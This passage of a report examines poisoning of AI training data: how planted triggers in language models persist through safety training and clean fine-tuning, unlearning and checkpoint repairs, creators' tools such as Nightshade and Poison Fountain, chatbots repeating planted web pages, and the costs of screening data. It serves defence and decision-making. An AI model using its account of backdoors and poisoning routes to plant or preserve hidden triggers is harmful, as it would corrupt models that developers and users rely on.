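Attempts to remove triggers planted during fine-tuning have also had mixed results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training on clean data deactivated a trigger in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues used about 100,000 clean examples to bring a trigger's success rate close to zero in an 8-billion-parameter model. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites an experiment called Sleeper Agents, in which planted behaviours resisted three standard kinds of safety training.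 The Sleeper Agents researchers had fine-tuned their models on large amounts of malicious data, which a website owner can't do.

### Training further on clean data

Continuing pretraining takes more computation than fine-tuning, but the developer needs only new, clean data and doesn't have to know what the poison does.

Shan and colleagues tested whether Nightshade's effect would fade in this way. They poisoned a concept in Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then trained the model on another 200,000 clean pictures. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

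That is strong evidence against waiting for routine updates to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the concept was beyond repair. The clean pictures were a random sample, and the concepts the team attacked had an average of 986,000 related pictures each in a dataset of about 600 million, or 0.16%. At that rate, 200,000 random pictures would include only about 330 related to the poisoned concept, fewer than the 500 poison samples. A developer that knew users were getting cats instead of dogs could train on 200,000 clean pictures of dogs. This would probably work much better, but the team did not test it.

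Triggers in language models also fade slowly. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia shortly before the end of its pretraining and then let it finish on clean data. The trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. For example, if the first 100 clean batches lowered a success rate from 100% to 80%, reaching 60% would take about 1,000 batches and reaching 40% about 10,000. How quickly it fell also depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. One trigger lost strength faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

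Further training repairs a general loss of accuracy better than it repairs targeted errors. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier whose accuracy fell to 69.6% when 1,250 of its 50,000 training pictures were poisoned. Removing those pictures and continuing training on the rest, with a tenth of the original computation, raised accuracy to 86.7%. A classifier retrained without the poison reached 89.2%, so the further training recovered 87% of the loss. The same method typically failed against poison that made the classifier mislabel one chosen picture.

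### Unlearning the poison samples

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain samples. The developer has to list those samples. The simplest method reverses the training updates that they would cause.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, including continued training, giving each one every poison sample and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. They used a small image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters that they had trained to judge film reviews. No method matched retraining against every kind of poison, and some worked on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. Reversing the updates reduced the effects of two kinds of poison on the image classifier. But when the poison had lowered general accuracy, reversing the updates left the classifier no more accurate than random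 guessing.

A common test of unlearning overstated how well the methods worked. It checks whether a model still treats the deleted samples as familiar, and most of the methods seemed to pass. The researchers then added faint random noise to some training pictures, kept a record of it, and still found traces of its influence on the model after unlearning.

The team proposed two reasons for the failures and supported them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned samples move a model's parameters further than the same number of clean samples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't push them back.

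*MUBox* (2025) found similar variation in another test on image classifiers. One method preserved accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not when unlearning 5,000.

A newer approach uses the developer's old checkpoints. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, start with a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model saw the bad documents. They train it briefly on only those documents, which gives a model θ₁. The difference between the two shows how the documents change the parameters, and the researchers subtract it from the contaminated model θ:

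θ(repaired) = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

α sets how much to subtract. The amount of computation depends on the number of bad documents, not on the size of the dataset.

In one test, the researchers trained two language models on false documents about well-known people and other subjects, then asked the models 1,051 questions about those subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters |
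|---|---|---|
| Never saw the false documents | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| Trained on the false documents | 44.3 | 37.6 |
| Repaired with a checkpoint from just before them | 64.0 | 47.8 |
| Repaired with the oldest checkpoint tested | 59.4 | 45.7 |
| Best of five other unlearning methods | 49.2 | 40.3 |

The most encouraging result for developers whose models have learned false facts is that the oldest OLMo 2 checkpoint was usable, even though the model trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens between that checkpoint and the false documents. Old checkpoints worked less well on a different test, which involved invented authors.

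The researchers had a complete list of the false documents and had added them all late in training. Poison scattered through pretraining is harder to remove this way, because the developer may have no checkpoint from before the model first trained on it. In another experiment, the method still worked after a small model had trained on 20 million more tokens, but it required a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the bad documents.

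Developers will often have an incomplete list of the poisoned samples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced an unlearning method for this situation that reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for the method it built on. *RapidUn* (2025) tested unlearning on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters when only about 40 of 799 poison samples were known. Of the four methods compared, its own best balanced forgetting the poison with keeping other knowledge. However, that poison had affected only a small set of parameters added for fine-tuning, which is a much easier case than poison from pretraining.

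According to *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, most studies of unlearning in language models use models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The review also says later fine-tuning could undo the repair, so a developer should retest a model after every later stage of training.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Shan and colleagues considered unlearning impractical for large image generators and wrote that a poisoned model has "few alternatives beyond regressing to an older model version". This is still reasonable advice for a developer that can't identify the poison samples. If the poison arrived in the latest update of an image generator, the developer loses only that update by going back. The older version won't help if it was trained on the same poisoned websites.

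A model trained in one long run has checkpoints instead of older versions, and these help only if the poison entered late. But shuffling the data scatters a website's pages through the whole run. If 250 poison samples are scattered at random, the model will on average reach the first one after 0.4% of the run, so almost every checkpoint will have been trained on some poison.

If the poison plants a trigger, however, the checkpoint doesn't have to be completely clean. After 30% of the run, the model would have seen about 75 of the 250 samples, and Souly and colleagues' models did not learn the trigger from 100. A developer that found and deleted the remaining 175 could probably resume from that checkpoint and save 30% of the run. With 1,000 poison samples in the data, the model would have seen 75 after only 7.5% of the run, so restarting would save much less. Souly and colleagues did not test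 such a restart.

When the damage depends on the share of poisoned data, there is no clear point where it began, because shuffling gives every part of the run about the same share. Resuming from an early checkpoint would take less retraining than starting over, but the developer would have to measure how quickly that checkpoint recovered on clean data.

To choose a checkpoint, the developer also has to know when the model was trained on each poison sample. Shuffling programs normally use a random number generator, so the developer can reconstruct the training order if it kept the exact dataset and the generator's starting number. Without that record, a developer with a complete list of poison samples still can't tell which checkpoint to use. Rezaei and colleagues urge developers to keep an index of when they train their models on each piece of information.

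Some developers could plan for this. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training methods that limit which data can influence each saved state of the model, so that developers can retrain from a state the unwanted data never influenced. Existing methods mostly apply to training after pretraining. Extending them to pretraining would mean keeping sources separate, which conflicts with the thorough shuffling that helps training run smoothly.

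### Retraining from scratch

Retraining is the only method guaranteed to remove the influence of every sample the developer deletes. But as Schoepf and Foster point out, undetected poison left in the data will put the trigger back into the new model.

If a dataset contains 1,000 documents that plant a trigger and the developer finds 95% of them, the remaining 50 are probably too few to work. If it finds only 80%, 200 remain, and the new model might learn the trigger again. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. Before paying for a second run, the developer should estimate how much poison its search has missed, for instance by hiding known samples in the data and counting how many it finds.

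### Deciding whether to repair, retrain or release

The developer has to compare future costs. Let H be the harm from releasing the model as it is instead of a clean one, including lost sales, refunds and legal claims. Let T be the cost of retraining, R the cost of attempting a repair, and p the chance that the repair works. T and R include the cost of delay. If a repair fails, the developer can still choose the cheaper of releasing and retraining, so the expected costs are

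release as is: H

retrain: T

attempt a repair first: R + (1 − p) × (the smaller of H and T)

A repair is worth attempting if

p > R ÷ (the smaller of H and T)

This assumes that retraining produces a clean model and that tests show whether the repair has worked.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example discovers the contamination when the $300 million training run ends. Repeating the run would cost $375 million for computing and staff. If the delay cost another $125 million, T would be $500 million. A repair that uses a tenth of the run's computation, the limit Pawelczyk and colleagues set, would cost $30 million. With another $20 million for staff, testing and a short delay, R would be $50 million. No study gives a reliable success rate for a model of this size, so p is assumed to be 50%.

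The best choice then depends on the harm. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Harm of releasing as is | Expected cost of attempting a repair | Cost of retraining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 500 | Release |
| 300 | 200 | 500 | Attempt a repair, and release if it fails |
| 2,000 | 300 | 500 | Attempt a repair, and retrain if it fails |

A fault in a rarely used programming library might cause $20 million of harm, while a trigger in a product that many businesses rely on might cause $2 billion. When the harm is $300 million, the repair is worth attempting even if it has only a 17% chance of success. But if the developer could cheaply reduce that harm to $40 million by blocking certain prompts, it should do so and release the model, because attempting the repair would then have an expected cost of $70 million.

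The calculation changes if a failed repair can look successful. In the $2 billion case, suppose the repair still has a 50% chance of working, but the developer sometimes doesn't notice a failure and releases the model. If the chance of an unnoticed failure is above about 13%, it is cheaper to retrain immediately. The misleading tests in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments show why a developer should take this risk seriously. A developer that knows the trigger can check it directly, but may not know whether the data contained other triggers.

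These formulas exclude the $675 million the developer has already spent, because it is a sunk cost. Letting such spending influence the choice is called the sunk cost fallacy. The developer's best choice would be the same if it had spent a tenth as much but faced the same future costs.

In practice, developers may find past spending hard to ignore. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives two reasons why they may prefer to update a contaminated model instead of withdrawing it: the "high costs already incurred in training" and the need to keep a service running. Only the second is a sound reason, because an interruption is a future cost. An expensive first run suggests that a second would be expensive too, but T already includes that. Managers who would have to explain a $675 million loss may still be tempted to release the model and hope that nobody notices the fault.

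A company may also underestimate H by counting only its own losses. If a model writes faulty code, the people who use the programs bear some of the losses, and they may never learn where the error came from. A developer that leaves their losses out of H will release contaminated models too often, even if it ignores its past spending.

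## Has poisoning by creators cost any developer a training run?

Research and press coverage of creators' tools describe no developer that lost, restarted or withdrew a model because of them. The reported incidents are milder: faulty documents in a public web archive, a page of gibberish in a training dataset, and chatbots that repeated planted jokes. But companies rarely explain why a training run failed, so the lack of a reported loss is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

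The OECD's *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (December 2023), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classes artists' poisoning as a hazard because the news article behind it reported no actual harm. The entry predates Nightshade's public release, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three tools into archives and datasets, but they trained no models on it and so couldn't measure any damage.

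A company would have good reasons to keep such a loss quiet. Announcing it could worry customers and encourage more poisoning. It would also confirm that the company had copied work without permission, which could matter in a copyright lawsuit. A company may also have noticed that a model was weak without learning that poison was the cause.

How much the silence tells us depends on how likely a loss would be to become public. Let p be the probability we would otherwise give to such a loss, and d the chance that we would have heard about it. Having heard nothing, we should lower the probability to

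p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If p and d are both 10%, the result is 9%, so the silence barely lowers the estimate. If d were 90%, the result would be 1%. Since d is probably low, it is more useful to ask how much poison has reached training data.

### Chatbots that repeat a planted web page

The best-known stories of successful "poisoning" in 2026 involve live search, not training. In February, a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog-eating reporters, which put the journalist first in a championship that doesn't exist. Less than a day later, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the story, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) introduced the story by saying that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data.

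Training can't explain that speed, because a large training run takes months and post-training follows. But many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add what they find to the prompt, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. A model can then summarise a false page as easily as a true one. The journalist later added a line saying the article was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to give it more weight, which suggests that they were using the current page. A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security who had tried something similar also attributed the effect to retrieved text.

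DuckDuckGo's AI search results made a similar mistake in June 2026, falsely stating that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the AI's poor handling of its sources and partly to a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to pick up. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and the rumour could appear without any of those companies retraining a model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) nevertheless presents the episode as an example of groups poisoning language models.

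A company can fix a false search result by excluding the page, without changing the model, whereas a falsehood in the model's parameters may require the repairs or retraining described earlier. A tester can tell the two problems apart by asking the same question with web search turned off. If the false answer disappears, the model was probably repeating a page it had just found. The same page could still enter a training dataset months later, and the falsehood could then end up in the parameters too.

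### From downloads to training data

Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in five days. By March 2025 it had more than 2 million downloads, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), which reported more than 5 million for Glaze. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* later reported almost 7 million for Glaze. The Glaze figures are weak evidence of damage to large models, because Glaze isn't designed to affect them.

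Nightshade's download count doesn't show how many altered pictures exist. Some people download a program and never use it, and others download several versions. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who runs each new picture through both tools, said in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art* that protecting a single image can take hours. The artist then has to publish the picture, a crawler has to save it, and a developer has to keep it in the data for a training run. The published download figures don't include counts for any of these later steps.

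As a rough estimate, suppose 2 million downloads led to 2 million altered pictures in a dataset the size of LAION-5B, which has about 5.8 billion. About one picture in 2,900 would be poisoned. If artists spread their efforts evenly over 1,000 subjects, each subject would have 2,000 poisoned pictures. Under the 2% rule from Shan and colleagues' experiments, it would take about 14,000 poisoned pictures to corrupt "alien" in that dataset and about 121,000 to corrupt "dragon". Artists would therefore have to concentrate on a few subjects, or on very rare ones, to have much effect.

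Discussion on Reddit also suggests that far fewer people use these tools than download them. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts made in 25 communities between November 2022 and June 2026 for tools and actions directed against AI. They counted 465 mentions of Nightshade and 64 of Poison Fountain. In a separate review of discussions about nine tools, some of which don't poison data, only 57 threads contained a claim that somebody had used one. Artists may well use Nightshade without posting about it on Reddit, so these numbers are better for comparing tools than for estimating total use.

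Poison Fountain's supporters aim to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to a blog post on bubbles.town. At about four bytes per token, that would be 250 billion tokens a day, enough to equal the size of a 10-trillion-token training run in 40 days. Its known reach is tiny by comparison. Zhang and colleagues looked for output from publicly disclosed tools in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 and checked the saved pages individually.

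| Source of the pages | Copies saved by Common Crawl | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own address | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a maze for crawlers | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's homemade maze | 179 | 55 |

All of these pages came from sites run by the tools' own developers. The researchers also checked one independent website that served Poison Fountain's material, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The researchers may have missed other participating sites, especially if their owners never announced their participation. But Poison Fountain also seems small, since its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community.

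So far, the researchers have traced only one page of tool output into a finished training dataset. They found it by searching more than 443 million documents in FineWeb. The page came from Nepenthes and contained nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain appeared, so the search could not show whether newer datasets contain Poison Fountain's code.

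Common Crawl may greatly understate what AI companies' own crawlers collect. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a fictitious company with a practically endless supply of randomly assembled pages. Silvers left the site open to every bot, and in five months it answered a billion requests, including 248 million from Alibaba's crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

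At its busiest, the site sent about 1,500 pages a second, or 1.5 gigabits before compression, which is roughly 125 kilobytes per page. If that page size was typical, the site served about 0.8 terabytes a day, so Poison Fountain's target is within reach of a single popular trap. But serving a page is much easier than getting a developer to train on it. Nearly all of Silvers's pages shared one domain name, so a developer that recognised the trap could delete those pages with one rule. That wouldn't work against Poison Fountain's material, which is on other people's websites.

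### What developers have said

Developers have said very little about creators' tools. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked how they might respond to Nightshade. For a later article, the magazine contacted the companies behind DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson avoided data poisoning but said OpenAI kept working to make its products "more robust against this type of abuse".

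This remark is weak evidence that Glaze and Nightshade work, though 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* takes it as a sign that they do. OpenAI mentions no damaged model and no change in how it collects data. A company may call something abuse simply because it objects to it, and security teams also prepare for attacks that have never succeeded.

Shan told Keegan in 2023 that developers' silence made it hard to know whether they were worried or had already found a way around the problem. He had also noticed that OpenAI's newest image generator blocked prompts naming artists born since about 1900, which he attributed to lawsuits. Such a restriction can hide poisoning, because if a product blocks an illustrator's name, users will never see that the model has learned the wrong style for it, and the developer has little reason to care.

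### Has poison made unlicensed data more expensive?

The Nightshade team wants to make licences the sensible choice for developers, and poisoning could achieve that without damaging a model or ruining a training run. Zhao suggested to Scientific American that the time it takes to clean copied pictures might be enough. Building a detector and running it over billions of images takes time and computing power, even if it catches every altered image.

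It is hard to find evidence that any developer has lost a training run to poisoning by creators. When Keegan interviewed Shan in 2023, Adobe and Getty were already offering image generators that they said used only licensed pictures. Nightshade wasn't publicly released until a few months later, so it can't have caused those decisions, and copyright lawsuits are a more likely explanation. Poisoning could have contributed to later licensing deals, but no one can separate its influence from that of the lawsuits unless a developer discloses its reasons or publishes what it spends on detection.

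Zhao also makes the stronger claim that enough poison leads to "model implosion". In a talk reported by University of Chicago Magazine, he said that a model becomes useless once artists have poisoned 500 prompts. His team's experiments did produce that result, but a third of the training pictures in the short SDXL update were poison. Nothing known about Nightshade's use suggests that poison makes up anywhere near that share of a large developer's dataset.

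Critics doubt that the tools hurt developers much. Large developers already filter what they collect, replace captions and sometimes rewrite text, and they can use licensed material or copies of the web that predate the tools instead. Shan himself thought that companies might have enough data to stop scraping for a while, though he expected them to resume because a model has to learn about new things. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that Nightshade and Glaze are "not future-proof tools". Micah Goldblum of New York University, who has built similar tools, said that changes in how AI models work could make them obsolete.

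Some of the criticism comes from people who have tried to defeat the tools. In Reddit communities that favour AI or debate it, Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts about removing or bypassing image protections or training on protected pictures. Fourteen reported a removal tool, code for one, or a training test in which the protection failed. The tests are anecdotal, and people who tried and failed may not have posted, but the results fit the research on LightShed and other cleaning methods.

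The critics also point out that image generators and language models have kept improving since the tools appeared, which is strong evidence that poison hasn't crippled the industry. Smaller losses are still possible, because a model can improve overall while drawing one artist's style badly, and it might have improved slightly more on cleaner data. On the present evidence, the critics are probably right about the large models. The extra cost of dealing with Nightshade or Poison Fountain looks small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading developer spends on a single run, and the known amounts of poison are far too small to ruin one.

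### The nearest parallel: illegal images in LAION-5B

The closest documented case of a developer learning too late about bad training data did not involve poisoning. Stability AI trained its image generators using LAION-5B, a dataset of links to images. In December 2023, after developers had already trained models on the dataset, researchers at Stanford University reported that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. A cleaned version came out in August 2024.

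The danger with those images was that a model might learn what they showed. Nobody had altered them to make a model learn something wrong, but the case still shows how late contamination can come to light. Cleaning the dataset protected models that developers trained on the new version, but it did not change the ones they had already trained.

The Stanford researchers could examine the links because LAION had published them. Outsiders can't examine the private datasets behind most leading models. If one of those datasets contained a damaging amount of creators' poison, only the developer could find it, and the public would learn of it only if the developer or someone who worked there disclosed it.

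## How much vetting of data is worth paying for?

A developer should pay for a data check when it costs less than the losses it is likely to prevent. An automatic scan of the whole dataset costs so little next to a $300 million training run that it can be worth paying for even if serious contamination is very unlikely. An inaccurate filter can cost the developer far more than the scan by throwing away good data. Checks on where data came from also help, but most of them guard against people tampering with someone else's files and let through work poisoned by its own creator.

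### Comparing the cost of screening with the expected loss

Screening pays when

C + V < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the cost of screening, including processor time and staff. V is the value of the clean data that screening wrongly discards. The probability that poison seriously damages the model is p₀ without screening and p₁ with it, and L is the loss that damage would cause.

Suppose a final training run costs $300 million and screening the data costs 1% of that, or $3 million. If contamination would cost the developer the whole run, and screening discards no clean data, screening is worth paying for when it lowers the probability of contamination by more than 3 ÷ 300, or one percentage point. If the developer could restart from a checkpoint and lose only a fifth of the run, or $60 million, screening would have to lower the probability by more than five points. Including the costs of staff and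 delay raises the loss and so lowers the threshold. Replacing a model cost $500 million in the earlier example, and at that loss a reduction of more than 0.6 points is enough.

Screening can't reduce the probability by more than p₀. If the chance of losing the run is only 0.5%, even a perfect screen saves $1.5 million on average, less than its $3 million cost. Nobody has reported a developer losing a run to creators' poison, so the chance of a total loss is probably low, and most of the benefit may come from preventing smaller faults. If screening cuts the chance of a $500 million loss by 0.2 percentage points and the chance of a $20 million fault by 10 points, it saves an average of $1 million on the first and $2 million on the second, which just covers its cost.

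A detector's recall doesn't show how far the probability falls. A filter can catch most of the documents that carry a trigger and still leave enough for the trigger to work, in which case p₁ is about the same as p₀.

An additional check is worth paying for only if it costs less than the expected losses it prevents among the cases earlier checks miss. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing a $300 million training run, and a first check costing $200,000 reduces that chance to 0.5%. A second check costs $3 million and prevents 80% of the losses that would otherwise occur. Used alone, it would save an expected $4.8 million, but after the first check it saves only $1.2 million, which is less than it costs.

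### When a filter throws away good data

The next table adds the cost of discarding clean data to the $3 million example. Losing 1% of the clean data is counted as losing 1% of the cost of the run, or $3 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| False positive rate | Value of clean data discarded | Total cost | Fall in probability needed if the whole run is at stake | If a fifth of the run is at stake |
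|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 point | 5 points |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 1% | 3 | 6 | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10% | 30 | 33 | 11 points | 55 points |

The older Nightshade filters had a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, the discarded data costs ten times as much as the screening, so a developer would need a strong reason to expect contamination before using such a filter on all its data.

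The assumed value of clean data is probably too high for ordinary web text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, most of them presumably harmless, and they replaced these by repeating some of the remaining documents. The model averaged 55.5% on four tests of general ability, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on unfiltered data.

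Discarding data can even improve a model. The filter used to make FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages, kept only 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), models trained on those tokens did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on other open web datasets.

These filters removed material that was plentiful or low-quality, but a poison detector may remove material that is neither. If it mostly misflags unusual drawing styles or rarely used programming libraries, the developer could lose most of its data on those subjects even though the overall false positive rate is low.

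### Measured costs of scanning a dataset

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the computation needed for filtering by doing it in two stages. A program first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, and documents with fewer than two matches went straight into the training set. A classifier, which was a small language model, then judged whether the other 8.4% dealt with the unwanted subject. Building and running this filter took 0.83% of the computation used for training, or 0.61% in a lighter version that used the classifier only on the data for the last stage of training.

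About 70% of that computation went into building the filter, mostly into generating and labelling examples with a much larger model. A developer can build the filter once and reuse it. Running it took about 0.25% of the training computation, and that share should be even smaller when training a larger model, because training on each token takes more computation while classifying it takes the same amount.

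However, the scan looks much larger when measured in machine time. It occupied 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 used by a training run. The scan's published operation counts imply that the processors worked at only about 1% of the speed they reached in training, so better scheduling could probably have saved most of those hours. A developer that rents its processors by the hour should budget for the hours, since it pays the same rate when they are idle.

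Other tools have roughly similar costs. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that scored 322 million documents for factual accuracy and teaching quality in about 2,300 processor-hours. *SemPurify* (2026) presents a method that uses an image generator to remove backdoor triggers from small pictures in 0.51 seconds each. The table scales these measurements up to 10 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, or to 600 million pictures. It assumes $4 per processor-hour, although the processors differed in type.

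| Tool | Amount processed | Time measured | Estimated cost for a full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 hours | $16,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter | 550 billion tokens | 2,880 hours | $210,000 |
| *Edu-QuRating* | 322 million documents | 2,300 hours | $290,000 |
| *SemPurify* | 50 pictures | 0.51 seconds per picture | $340,000 |

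A developer can classify data without graphics processors. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that a simpler classifier can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs.

All four estimates are below 0.12% of the cost of a $300 million run. A $16,000 scan that could detect serious poison would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing the run by about 0.005 percentage points. But these tools check for educational value, a dangerous subject or a backdoor trigger, and none has been shown to find Nightshade pictures or Poison Fountain's code. The figures therefore cover only the cost of examining every sample, and a developer would also have to pay to build a detector that works.

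For a small image model, even examining the data takes a lot of computing time. At 0.51 seconds per picture, cleaning 600 million pictures would take 85,000 processor-hours, more than half of the 150,000 used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. Two of the slower methods tested alongside SemPurify needed 12 and 15 seconds per picture. Foerster and colleagues' LightShed should be faster than any method that relies on an image generator, since it only passes a picture through an autoencoder.

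The full $3 million would buy a much closer reading of the text. It would pay for a language model with about 54 billion parameters to read all 10 trillion tokens once, assuming two operations per parameter per token and 400 trillion operations per second. The model's accuracy matters far more than the cost of running it. The best language model that Zhang and colleagues tested on Poison Fountain's output wrongly flagged about 18% of sound documents. At that rate, the developer would discard clean data worth $54 million, 18 times the cost of the reading.

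A two-stage design reduces this problem too. If a cheap first filter sent only 8.4% of the documents to the language model, the model would wrongly discard at most about 1.5% of the dataset, worth $4.5 million, and reading those documents would cost about $250,000. But the first filter must catch nearly all the poison, because the language model doesn't check the remaining documents.

### Recording where data came from

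Provenance records reduce the loss from poisoned data, though they rarely keep it out. If a developer has recorded each sample's source and when the model trained on it, they can delete everything from a bad source and choose a checkpoint to restart from. If this cuts the loss from a whole $300 million run to a fifth of it, and the chance of contamination is 1%, the records are worth $2.4 million on average.

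Records of where data came from can't show that a sample is harmless. If an artist posts an image poisoned with Nightshade on their own website, the records will still have the right name, web address and date.

Provenance tools for whole datasets are too coarse to help with small amounts of poison. *Datasig* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, introduces a tool that reduces a dataset to a compact fingerprint. People can compare fingerprints without seeing the data, for instance to check whether a model may have been trained on a dataset later found to be compromised. The fingerprint uses MinHash, which estimates how much two collections overlap. Replacing 250 documents among 260 million would almost never change that estimate.

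### Checking whether files have changed

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures, sometimes years after the list was made. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that whoever controls an address by then can supply a different picture. In each of the ten datasets they studied, a person with $1,000 could have bought enough expired addresses to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures.

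Creators don't need to buy anything, because they already control their own sites. An illustrator can replace every picture in an old online portfolio with a Nightshade version at the same address, and a developer working from an old list of addresses will download the new files.

The defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if any part of the file does. The people who compile the list publish a hash for every picture, and the developer discards any download whose hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then began publishing hashes for six of the datasets.

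This check would stop the illustrator's replacements, but it would also reject files that changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures and found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online. If nearly all of those changes were innocent, the check's false positive rate would be far higher than any in the table above.

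A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture, so using one would keep more of the data. Carlini and colleagues rejected it as a defence because an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original. Nightshade's changes are small by design, so some of its pictures might pass without this extra effort.

A developer that kept its own copy of the first download can avoid the dilemma by training on the old file. Hashes offer no protection against a picture that was already poisoned when somebody first listed it. They also help little with a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with.

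### Comments, repeated crawls and waiting periods

Graf and colleagues suggest separating visitors' comments from the rest of a page, then deleting them or filtering them more strictly. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account, but they haven't tested either measure. Deleting comments would remove little from most websites, since few pages have any, but it could remove the useful answers from forums where visitors write them. It would stop strangers from planting text but not the site's owner, so it is almost irrelevant to creator poisoning.

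Text in automatically placed advertisements is a smaller worry. Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach datasets built from a page's source code, because the browser loads the advertisements after the source code. A developer that renders pages to detect ShieldFont would also load the advertisements and have to remove them separately.

Comparing successive crawls could show when an established page suddenly changes. This should work well when a writer adds ShieldFont to an old article, because the developer can use the real words from the earlier crawl instead. The developer has to store old versions to do this, and the comparison can't help with an article that used the font from the start.

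Carlini and colleagues also propose a comparison across websites, in which a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different sites. A poisoner would then have to alter all of them. This rule suits news photographs and product pictures better than an illustrator's work, which may appear on only one site, so the developer would lose most original art, whether or not it was poisoned.

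A waiting period helps when someone is checking the source for mistakes. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors of the English Wikipedia undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day before applying the editors' corrections to a copy would therefore leave a fifth as many malicious edits as waiting five minutes. Smaller Wikipedias may need a longer wait, since Carlini and colleagues found 22 of the 35 other language editions they studied easier to poison than the English one.

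Nobody edits an artist's portfolio in this way, so waiting a day would not help there. Waiting longer gives researchers time to develop detectors, but LightShed appeared almost two years after the Nightshade paper, and a model whose newest pictures were two years old would lack recent products, people and styles. The developer could instead hold back only new material from sources that seem likely to contain poison.

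### Licences and opt-outs

A developer who licenses data gets the files directly from the owner, who gains nothing by poisoning them and can promise in the contract not to. Licensing is the only measure discussed here that changes the creator's reasons for poisoning. It is less reliable when the seller is a platform that hosts other people's work. Some of those people may have uploaded images poisoned with Nightshade before the platform made the deal, so the developer still needs to screen the files.

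Honouring opt-outs is almost free, since a crawler only has to read robots.txt and skip the listed pages. It avoids traps meant only for crawlers that ignore the rules, including those on forums that use the Poison Fountain add-on with its default settings. However, the developer loses the good pages that are opted out. Opt-outs also don't cover copies. If a fan reposts a picture altered with Nightshade on a site that allows crawling, the developer will collect it without breaking any rule.

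### What the security agencies advise

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, such as defence contractors, government departments and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from, which users can add to but not delete from. It also recommends checking hashes and asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised material.

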